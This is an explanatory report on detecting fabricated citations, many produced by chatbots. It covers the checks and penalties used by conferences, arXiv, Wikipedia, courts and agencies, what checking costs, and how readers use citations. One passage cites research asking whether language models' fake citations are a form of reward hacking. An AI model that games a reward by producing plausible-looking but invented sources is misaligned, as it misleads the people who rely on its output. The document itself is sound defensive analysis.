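Flagging a doubtful source is most useful while the author can still change the text. A flag on a draft takes a minute of the writer's time. After publication, the same flag may lead to a correction, a ban or a news story, even if the tool was wrong.

### From the draft to the reader

| Where the check runs | Who sees the flag | Who can still correct the error | What a false flag costs |
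|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tool | The author | The author, in private | A short search |
| Submission | The institution's staff, and the author if they pass it on | The author, if the rules allow it | An exchange of emails, or a wrongful rejection |
| Review | Reviewers and editors | The author, through the editor | Reviewers' time and some of their trust |
| Publication | Editors or officials | The author, against a deadline | A delay or a lost acceptance |
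| Reader's browser | Anyone who has the tool | Only the author or publisher, who may not see the flag | The author's reputation |

Checks in the writing tool do the least harm when they are wrong, but authors have to choose to run them. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, lists about ten free or paid checkers, several of which run on the author's computer. Tay also reports that 41.5% of the researchers in Xu and colleagues' survey copied reference entries without checking them. An organisation can require its staff to run a check before sign-off, but it can't require this of the people who write to it.

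An institution can check everyone's citations at submission. A public agency's web form could show a resident the message "We couldn't find this report. Can you add a link?" and let them fix the entry. But a deliberate fabricator can resubmit until nothing triggers a warning. The agency can limit this by showing residents only whether a source was found, and showing staff alone the checks on whether it supports the claim and where it came from.

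Reviewers catch some false references, but Russinovich and colleagues conclude that peer review alone does not reliably enforce citation integrity. In 2026, reviewers for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found many citations of non-existent works, and the organisers rejected those papers. When the organisers checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more such citations in over 100 of them. According to ACL's *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, they ran an automated system at that stage because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to be anonymous. A checker that runs offline would remove much of the reason to wait until then.

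After publication, the publisher has to correct the record in public. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that Springer Nature retracted because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

Only a check in the reader's browser covers publishers who never check anything, and outsiders found the errors in the South African policy and the American grant notices. But readers see the flag before the author can reply. A browser tool should therefore report "not found in these indexes" and link to the searches it ran. Only people who have investigated the citation should call it fake.

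### What institutions do about false references

arXiv has the best-known penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media reports that the examples included hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the chatbot. After the year, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

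arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder sequel. In CERN Courier (2026), Sigurðsson says that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases" and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. A section chair has to confirm each ban, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone added them without their consent. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration.

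arXiv's rule has a weakness in its trigger. Moderators need evidence of AI generation, and a false reference seldom proves that a machine wrote it. ACL avoided the problem by applying its rule to any non-existent reference, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". Senior organisers confirmed every flag by hand and then rejected the papers, although some authors had probably already booked travel. The statement offers no appeal. ACL's executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit in the normal way.

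ICLR checked references earlier. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes a system that looked them up in several databases and on the web. The system raised many false flags, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers assigned to each paper reviewed its flags, and then the program chairs reviewed them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed false reference and allowed appeals in case of mistakes.

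ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is more cautious. A substantial falsehood produced by a language model "might lead to desk rejection" (rejection without further review). Authors must disclose many uses of AI, but ICLR only recommends disclosure when they use it to find literature or format references, and this is how many false references get into papers.

Two other language-processing conferences have gone further. EMNLP published the clearest thresholds, which Paperpal, a company that sells a reference checker, describes in its Chinese-language post *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026). EMNLP rejected a paper if at least one cited title did not exist, or if at least three references each had half or more of the author names wrong. In August it announced that it had rejected 258 papers with 1,166 authors. It also referred the cases to ACL's ethics committee and said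 it would recommend limits on next year's submissions for 35 authors who had more than one rejected paper.

EACL, the European counterpart of ACL's conference, will use GPTZero's software to check every bibliography for its 2027 meeting, and senior organisers will verify the flags. A single "unverifiable" reference may lead to a paper's rejection and bar all its authors from the 2027 and 2028 meetings. "Unverifiable" is a risky criterion for such a penalty because the software relies on academic databases, which lack much grey literature.

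Under a Wikipedia rule of August 2025, administrators may delete an article without the usual week of discussion if, in the words of Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, it "could only plausibly have been generated by large language models" and nobody seems to have reviewed it. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* describes the signs, which include leftover chatbot phrases, invented books and studies, and sources on an unrelated subject, such as a paper about a beetle in an article on computer science. Wikipedia's general procedure for speedy deletion advises nominators to notify the page's creator, and an administrator can restore a deleted page.

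Courts have an advantage over all these institutions because the opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He found bad faith partly because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after others questioned whether they existed. Under the federal rule he applied, a judge must give lawyers notice and a chance to respond, and may impose only sanctions that are enough to deter a repetition.

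| Institution | Trigger | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Clear evidence of unchecked AI output | One-year ban, then sometimes peer review first | Yes |
| ACL 2026 | Any non-existent work, confirmed by hand | Rejection after acceptance | None mentioned |
| ICLR 2026 | Non-existent work or grossly wrong details, confirmed by hand | Rejection | Yes |
| EMNLP 2026 | One non-existent title, or three references with mostly wrong authors | Rejection, ethics referral | None mentioned |
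| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Possible rejection and bar from two meetings | None mentioned |
| Wikipedia | Unreviewed AI text, including invented sources | Deletion of the page | An administrator can restore it |
| US federal courts | A filing the lawyer did not reasonably check | Fine or other sanction | To a higher court |

### Checking the person instead

American lawmakers worried about floods of comments have focused on who sends them. Representative Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 13 July. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins says the work began before AI, when many identical comments turned out to come from false profiles.

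The committee approved an amended bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19. According to Legis1, every Republican who voted supported it and every Democrat opposed it, although Higgins said the amendments had addressed the Democrats' concerns. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed no later step in August.

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require federal agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Where practicable, agencies would also have to identify and label comments that belong to a mass campaign. The White House budget office would have 240 days to issue guidance, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report within two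 years on how common computer-generated comments are and how they affect rules.

The bill does not address the sources that comments cite. It would require the agency to confirm only that a human had sent each comment, so a person could paste in a chatbot's letter with five invented studies, or sign that letter with a neighbour's name, and still pass.

The bill as Higgins introduced it would also have let agencies post a single copy of a mass comment, with a count of the others. The committee dropped this provision, so outsiders could still check the reference list of every letter in a campaign.

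GAO noted in a 2019 report that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, does not require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify commenters' identities. Stricter identity checks would stop some impersonation, but they would discourage people with reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee commenting on a rule that affects their employer. They also would not stop a real, named resident from citing an invented study in good faith.

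Another approach is to check whether a machine wrote the text. NeurIPS did this in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the organisers announced that they would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) under their AI policy. They asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. NeurIPS ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false flags, but an author accused of using AI still has no simple way to disprove it, whereas one accused of inventing a source can send a copy.

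According to *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR's organisers used AI-text detectors only to choose which papers to examine. ICLR acted only if an organiser then found something concrete, such as a false reference.

Wikipedia editors now judge the contributor as well as check the source. If they determine that someone has a history of using AI, they may undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing each one, as described on Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content. Anyone can restore the text after taking steps that may include checking that the sources are reliable and support it. This saves a lot of work but removes some sound text until somebody has time to check it.

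### Dockets, consultations and social platforms

Federal agencies must by law consider all the views or data that people submit, as Oversight Committee chairman James Comer points out, so they can't reject comments as a conference rejects papers. An invented study contains no data, but the resident who cited it still has a view, and perhaps relevant experience. The agency can therefore keep the comment on the public docket, record that staff could not find the source, and leave the study out of its summary of the evidence.

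Many commenters are anonymous or don't answer emails, so asking each of them about a source may not work. Before making a decision, agencies could instead publish a list of the sources they couldn't find and invite anyone to supply a copy. If the list were organised by source rather than by comment, a report cited in 4,000 letters would appear only once, and no commenter's name would appear next to an accusation. The same approach would suit a local council's consultation.

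Social platforms seldom ask people to cite anything in a post. The exception is the notes that volunteers write to accompany misleading posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X began requiring a source for each proposed note in October 2023, and Meta required a supporting link when it announced its own notes in March 2025. These rules ensure that a note has a link, but raters have to open it to find out whether it supports the note.

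The requirement is hard to meet for a volunteer reporting that a study doesn't exist, because no page records its absence. The best substitute is a link that readers can check, such as the contents page of the journal issue where the study supposedly appeared. For a chimeric reference, the note can link to the real paper. A platform that also uses an automated checker could send the checker's flags to these volunteers, or warn users before they post, instead of labelling posts automatically.

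### Whether one false reference should be enough

Supporters of strict penalties treat a false reference as evidence of how the author works. Dietterich argues that if authors did not check what the model produced, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Most false references seem to come from carelessness, which people can correct if the penalty is severe enough. Checking 40 references takes an afternoon at most, and the threat of a year's ban gives authors a strong reason to do it.

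Others consider the offence minor. Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who regards such references as "very much typos" that don't change a paper's conclusions. After the NeurIPS discoveries, *Machine learning research is not serious research* asked whether the organisers should retract the 53 papers, let the authors correct them or do nothing, and what one bad reference implies about the rest of a paper. An invented reference is a good reason to check the others, but it doesn't show that an experiment in the same paper is wrong.

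The strongest objection to automatic penalties is the tools' error rates. ICLR's 19,525 submissions had about 36 references each. Suppose a checker wrongly flagged one sound reference in 1,000, a far lower rate than that of any tool Badalova and Mayr tested. If the errors fell at random, about 3.5% of papers with perfect reference lists would still be flagged. If the organisers had rejected every flagged paper without checking the flags, they could have rejected nearly 700 sound papers, almost as many as the 779 they rejected that year for all procedural and content violations.

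Human confirmation removes most of these errors, but strict thresholds can still penalize innocent authors. Taken literally, EMNLP's rule would reject all 16 papers that probably got the same false title from a faulty "cite" button on a reviewing site. The rule more sensibly tolerates a few wrong author lists, and it could also tolerate a wrong title when the real work is easy to identify.

Group penalties are also hard to justify fully. The papers that EMNLP rejected averaged between four and five authors, and usually only one or two people handle the reference list. Under the ACL policy on publication ethics, every author agrees to be accountable for the whole work, which gives co-authors a reason to check one another. That can justify rejecting the shared paper, but a two-year bar on every author's other papers punishes people for work in which nobody has found a fault.

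Nobody has yet measured how well penalties deter offenders. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* warned of rejection and ineligibility, and 258 papers still broke the rule, but there might have been many more without the warning. Integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. If few offenders are caught, a heavy penalty falls on an unlucky minority. Checking everyone and imposing a lighter penalty is fairer and probably deters better.

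Spinellis would rather make false references harder to submit. Authors would embed in each paper the DOI agency's record for every cited work, and a program would check the embedded records against the agency's. The program would also count the references without a DOI, which someone would have to check by hand. This would work well for journals but badly for a letter that cites council minutes. Spinellis also wants venues to stop expecting long reference lists, because a long list no longer shows that the author has read much. Public agencies could do the same now by asking for only the two or three sources that matter most, with page numbers.

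### From flag to outcome

The procedure below suits a publisher, newsroom or agency that can contact the author. It draws on ICLR's repeated human checks and on the courts' practice of hearing from the lawyer first.

1. **Confirm that the flag is real.** Compare the extracted reference with the original document and rerun any lookup that failed. If the lookup never finished, the result is "not checked" and the author should hear nothing about it.
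2. **Have a person search.** The search should go beyond the indexes, to the publisher's site, a library catalogue or, for a report, the organisation that supposedly published it.
3. **Get a second opinion before any penalty or public statement.** The second person should repeat the search without seeing the first person's conclusion. Both should be able to point to a detail that is demonstrably false, such as a page range that belongs to another article.
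4. **Ask the author a neutral question.** "We could not find this work. Please send a copy or a link, and tell us which passage you relied on" accuses nobody. The message should give a deadline and explain what happens if there is no reply. Two weeks is reasonable for a journal or agency, while a newsroom may have only a day.
5. **Decide from the evidence and the reply**, using the table below.
6. **Offer an appeal** to somebody who took no part in the decision, and keep the searches so that this person can repeat them.

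| What the check and the reply establish | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The author produces the work | Withdraw the flag, tell the author and record which index lacked it |
| The work is real but the entry has errors | Correct the entry, with no penalty |
| The work is real but doesn't support the claim | Change or remove the claim |
| The work doesn't exist, and little depends on it | Remove it, check every other reference and, if the text is already public, publish a correction |
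| The work doesn't exist, and a main claim depends on it | Reject or withdraw the text until the author can support the claim |
| Several works don't exist, or the author defends one that the evidence shows is invented | Reject or withdraw the text and consider a ban or referral |
| The author doesn't reply | Give the source no weight, and state publicly only that nobody could find it |

If an author replaces an invented reference with a real one, someone still has to check that the new source supports the claim.

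The last row matters most for public comments, where silence is common and may mean only that an email never arrived. The sixth row reflects the New York case, in which the lawyers made things worse by defending the invented decisions. An author who admits the mistake at once should get a lighter outcome than one who sends a forged copy, or people will have little reason to answer the question truthfully.

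## What checking costs platforms, authors and readers

Investigating every flagged reference and writing to the authors takes staff, who cost far more than the software. Russinovich and colleagues scanned the papers of one conference with RefChecker for about $0.04 each, or a tenth of a cent per reference at about 39 references per paper. At $30 an hour, five minutes spent on a flagged reference costs $2.50, as much as scanning about 2,400 references.

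### From flags to working hours

The Swiss publisher Frontiers already runs its own checking program on submissions. Frontiers' head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill (2026), for the *Nature* feature *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, that the program flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, and that not all of the flagged problems turn out to be real. A person therefore has to look at about 500 of every 10,000 manuscripts.

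*Nature*'s reporters ran into the same limit. With the company Grounded AI, they scanned more than 4,000 publications from 2025, then checked by hand only the 100 that looked most suspicious. In 65 of these, they could not find at least one of the cited works. Another 22 had been flagged over genuine references, and 13 remained unclear. The program also found some risk in a few hundred more publications, which the reporters did not check. The count of 65 therefore depends partly on how many papers two journalists had time to check.

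Checking each of the 9,000 flags at the ICLR conference once, at five minutes per flag, would have taken 750 hours. The organisers could share that work among hundreds of volunteers, but a city council usually has only a few clerks.

### A budget for 20,000 comments

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and wants a person to follow up every flag. Nobody has published measurements of these inputs for public comments, so every value in the table is an assumption.

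| Input | Assumed value | Why this value |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20,000 | About as many as the South Coast air quality agency received |
| References per comment | 2 | A guess, since many comments cite nothing |
| Share fabricated | 5% | One letter in ten comes straight from a chatbot that invents half its references |
| Recall | 90% | Close to the better tools in Badalova and Mayr's small test |
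| False-flag rate | 10% or 1% | Both are lower than any tool managed in that test |
| Review time | 5 minutes per flag | A guess at a quick search by hand |

The comments contain 40,000 references, of which 2,000 are fabricated and 38,000 are sound. The tool catches 1,800 of the fabricated ones. With a 10% false-flag rate, it also flags 3,800 sound references, so staff have 5,600 flags to review, which takes about 467 hours. With a 1% rate, it flags only 380 sound references, so staff have 2,180 flags to review, which takes about 182 hours. At $30 an hour, the review costs about $14,000 with the 10% rate and $5,500 with the 1% rate.

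The scan itself would cost about $41 at RefChecker's rate, but probably more in practice, because letters cite more web pages and local reports than conference papers do, and these would more often need RefChecker's web search. Even at ten times the price, the scan would be a small part of the total cost.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the budget of 467 hours.

| Change | Flags | Hours |
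|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate of 51%, as RefChecker had in the test | 21,180 | 1,765 |
| False-flag rate of 1% | 2,180 | 182 |
| 1% of references fabricated | 4,320 | 360 |
| 10% of references fabricated | 7,200 | 600 |
| Recall of 50% | 4,800 | 400 |
| Recall of 100% | 5,800 | 483 |
| 15 minutes per flag | 5,600 | 1,400 |
| Half of the flags are repeats of the same references | 2,800 | 233 |

The false-flag rate affects review time most, because it varies so much between tools and kinds of text. Lowering it from 51% to 1% cuts review time by nine-tenths. Lowering it further saves little, since a tool that never flagged a sound reference would still produce 1,800 flags, which would take 150 hours to review. Recall hardly affects review time, though it determines how many fabrications get through. An agency choosing between two tools should therefore compare their false-flag rates first.

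Review time is the next most important input. Assuming five minutes for every flag is probably too simple, because confirming a fabricated reference takes longer than clearing a sound one. If a sound reference takes three minutes and a fabricated one takes 15, the review takes 640 hours at the 10% rate and 469 hours at the 1% rate. The better tool then saves about a quarter of the work, compared with three-fifths when every flag takes five minutes, because reviewers spend most of their time confirming fabrications.

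Staff can save more time by searching only once for a work that many letters cite, and by skipping flags on references that no argument depends on. Peer reviewers in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly suggested dividing the work between people and AI, either by type of task or by how important each citation is. They were reluctant to rely fully on AI verdicts because they didn't know how reliable the verdicts were.

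The budget also needs some hours for checking references that the tool passed, because the tool can pass fabricated ones. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated verifier to check citations written by language models. In an early stage, a second check disagreed with only about 4.3% of the verifier's "real" verdicts, so the researchers planned to trust them. On a later set, a blind hand check of 20 citations that the verifier had called real found that eight were fabricated. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from 22% to 61%, but even 22% is far worse than the early result. Checking 300 passed references would take an agency 25 hours and would expose a failure of that size.

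### Authors whose sources the indexes lack

An agency can save staff time by writing to every flagged author without searching first, but this shifts the work to the authors. If a resident needs 20 minutes to find a source again and send a copy, 3,800 false flags would take residents about 1,270 hours, nearly three times as long as the agency would have spent searching. If staff searched first and cleared three-quarters of the sound references, residents would spend about 320 hours. These figures are also assumptions, but they show why an agency should count residents' time as well as its own when judging a procedure.

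False flags also affect some people more than others. If indexes cover nine in ten sound references well, an average false-flag rate of 10% could mean that the tool flags 2% of those references and 82% of the rest. A resident who cites a well-known medical journal would then rarely hear from the agency, while someone who cites a parish survey, a 1970s engineering report or a newspaper in Somali would usually have to prove that it exists.

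Even in a well-indexed field, real references missing from the indexes can outnumber fabricated ones. İlter's second audit found 19 such references and 13 fabricated ones. İlter had to search outside the indexes to settle 46 of the 326 references left for review.

Checking by hand doesn't always clear the author either. *Nature*'s reporters couldn't reach a conclusion on 13 papers, some of which cited articles in regional journals not published in English. Authors who work in a second language may also introduce errors that look like a chatbot's. Springer Nature's director of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how an error arose, for example from a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. The publisher corrects such papers, but only if the author has kept the evidence.

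An agency can reduce this burden with little effort. Its form can ask for the title in the original language as well as in translation, and let people attach a photograph of the title page. Staff can keep a list of sources they have already confirmed, so that they don't query the next person who cites the parish survey. If an agency does none of this, people may learn to leave out local evidence and cite only indexed sources. Nobody has measured whether that happens, but it would be a bad result for a consultation meant to collect local knowledge.

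### Who pays for the indexes

Most checking tools depend on a few indexes that anyone can query for free, and other people's fees pay for much of that service. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* reports around a billion requests a month to its main public query service. Priem (2026), in *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)*, reported 1.5 billion a month for OpenAlex and said the number was growing fast. Neither index publishes how much of this traffic comes from reference checking, and AI research agents and ordinary bibliographic software use the same services.

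Both indexes have tightened their rules. Crossref revised its limits on 1 December 2025. A later Crossref announcement, *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, keeps the limit for looking up a single record at five requests a second, or ten for users who give a contact address. Searches have lower limits because they take more computing. At ten requests a second, a program could look up 40,000 DOIs in just over an hour. But letters to a council rarely include DOIs, so the program would have to search by title, under the lower limits.

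OpenAlex began to require a free registration key on 13 February 2026, and later set a price for each type of request. According to OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing*, looking up a work by its DOI is free, a thousand searches cost $1, and each user gets $1 of free use a day. Searching once for each of the 40,000 references in the budget would cost about $40, or nothing if the agency spread the searches over 40 days. Three searches per reference, to catch variant titles, would cost $120. OpenAlex says that revenue from paying customers subsidises the free use.

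These prices are trivial for an agency, but the load is a problem for the indexes. After an outage early in 2026, OpenAlex increased the number of server processes that answer requests from about 160 to 380, and acknowledged in *Following up on yesterday's API outage* that this was more expensive. In June, Crossref reported that one user was sending a very large number of requests and trying various ways around its limits, which slowed the free service for everyone. Pingoru's *Crossref incident* (2026), a copy of the notice on a site that monitors outages, doesn't identify the user or the purpose of the requests.

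An overloaded index can also cause false flags. Crossref advises people with many queries to store the results and to download its yearly file of all its records. OpenAlex also offers its full dataset for free. A large platform should work from such copies, because searching OpenAlex for 100 million references would cost $100,000 and burden other users. It should then look up very recent works online, because the copies won't include works added since they were made.

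### What readers do with citations

Someone else has to check citations because readers seldom do, even though citations can raise their trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot. Each person saw answers with no citations, one or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, but relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

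Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, about 10%. The researchers counted hovering over a citation as a check, even though it showed only the web address, so fewer people could have read a source. People who checked gave lower trust ratings, and those who checked random links trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations. Checking may work, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check.

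On Search Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI search tools and choose the better one, users preferred answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that citations unrelated to the claim (coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (0.29). Citing real but irrelevant studies would probably make a letter more credible to ordinary readers in the same way.

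Experts are less easily swayed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to scientific questions and preferred those whose citations were relevant and correctly attached to the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation by which its citation count exceeded its rival's. An answer that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These effects are small, and the researchers had access to the cited sources and were doing a task that required judgement. Most people who read a petition or a post are probably more like the users of Search Arena.

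Records of what people do online show even less checking than Ding and colleagues found.

| Readers | What researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia readers, 2020 paper | Clicks on references | About 1 in 300 page views |
| 900 American adults, March 2025 | Clicks on sources cited in Google's AI summaries | About 1% of visits to pages with a summary |
| 12 students using nine chatbots, July 2025 or later | Clicks on references | At most about 12% for any chatbot |

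The Wikipedia figures come from *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, 2020). At the click rate it reports, a page with 10,000 views gets about 29 clicks across all its references, so a false one among 30 might get a single click. Readers clicked references more often on short or low-quality pages, apparently because these pages didn't contain what they wanted.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed their panel's browsing for a month. They counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, so their count may be a little low. They found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of pages with a summary and 15% of pages without one.

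Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, report that the students in the third row often accepted an answer without looking at its references, even though they had been asked to judge how accurate each answer was. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to establish exactly how often people skip the references.

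People describe themselves as more careful than they appear in browsing records. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and about 95% reported verifying chatbot answers some of the time. Only 14 people said they always did. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common methods. The survey doesn't contradict the browsing records, because someone who opens one source in a hundred can truthfully report checking "some of the time".

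### Librarians and works nobody can find

The few readers who follow up an invented reference often ask a librarian for it. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite published works or archival documents that don't exist. This one library's estimate covers all questions that staff believe a chatbot wrote, including those with sound references.

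Archival citations are harder to check than journal citations. A librarian can look through the contents of a journal issue, but a letter or photograph may exist in only one copy and appear in no catalogue. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". The library plans to ask people to vet their sources and disclose when one came from AI, and will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. People with genuine but obscure requests may then get less help. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has its own archives, also warns that chatbots invent archival references, and recommends looking in online catalogues or published scholarship instead.

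In January 2026, WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* described a growing number of such requests. A columnist for Information Today, a trade publication for librarians, had expected the requests to fall as people learned about the problem, but wrote that they "keep coming". A hospital librarian told Retraction Watch that false references in journals also affect the literature searches that inform patient care. These accounts come from people who deal with the requests, and nobody has added up the hours the requests take.

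Researchers named in false references also lose time. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic notice in 2026 that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the reference and that the error didn't affect the conclusions. Checking the reference before publication would have taken a few minutes.

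### What a mark beside a reference implies

A platform that has paid for checks may want to show readers the results. It can put a warning beside references it couldn't find, or a mark of approval beside those it could. Either may change how readers judge everything else on the page.

Most of the evidence on warnings comes from news headlines. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of experiments, concludes that fact-check labels can help people judge the labelled item. It also describes an "implied truth effect", in which people consider unlabelled false headlines more accurate when other headlines carry labels. Another experiment in the review found no such effect, so the size of the risk is uncertain. In the budget above, the tool misses 200 fabricated references, which would appear without a warning among about 34,000 sound ones.

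One remedy is to mark some confirmed items as true, so that a missing label no longer looks like approval. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that doing so for headlines reduced this effect. But readers who saw "verified" beside most references in a list would probably distrust the rest, including the parish survey and the Somali newspaper. Platforms that use such marks should therefore give unindexed sources a neutral label, such as "not in the databases we searched".

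People also read more into a label than it can justify. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about labels showing a chatbot's confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Others took the confidence level to mean the chance that the answer was right, or the share of the answer that came from the source.

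Their experiment suggests that labels have only a small influence on average. Each of 5,151 participants saw one chatbot answer, which was right or wrong and carried a confidence label, source icons, both or neither. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5 and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, which few readers outside an experiment ever do, the type of label no longer made a measurable difference. The participants also saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open a source, and none of the labels indicated that a person had verified anything.

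Students in *Verified, not generated* (2026) took a university course that used AI-written study materials labelled "expert-verified". They relied on the label instead of checking for themselves, and they trusted it because they knew the person who checked the materials from their tutorials. An anonymous platform would probably earn less of that trust. The paper also warns that a label may stay in place after the checks have become cursory, for example when the volume of AI material grows faster than the time available to check it. Platforms that check references would face the same pressure, especially during a flood of comments.

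The worst misunderstanding would be for readers to think that a mark showing a source exists also means the source supports the claim. Miscitations of real works would earn the mark too, and the word "verified" could make them more convincing than they were unchecked. Nobody has yet tested this with reference lists, but Search Arena users gave irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as relevant ones, even without a mark.

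A platform can lower the risk by describing the check instead of calling the citation "verified", for example "Found in Crossref on 3 December 2026. Nobody has checked whether it supports this claim." This takes no extra staff time, and the date lets others see how old the check is. For the few citations that someone has compared with the source, the platform can show the passage. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links, because an excerpt let them see which part of the answer came from the source without searching for it.
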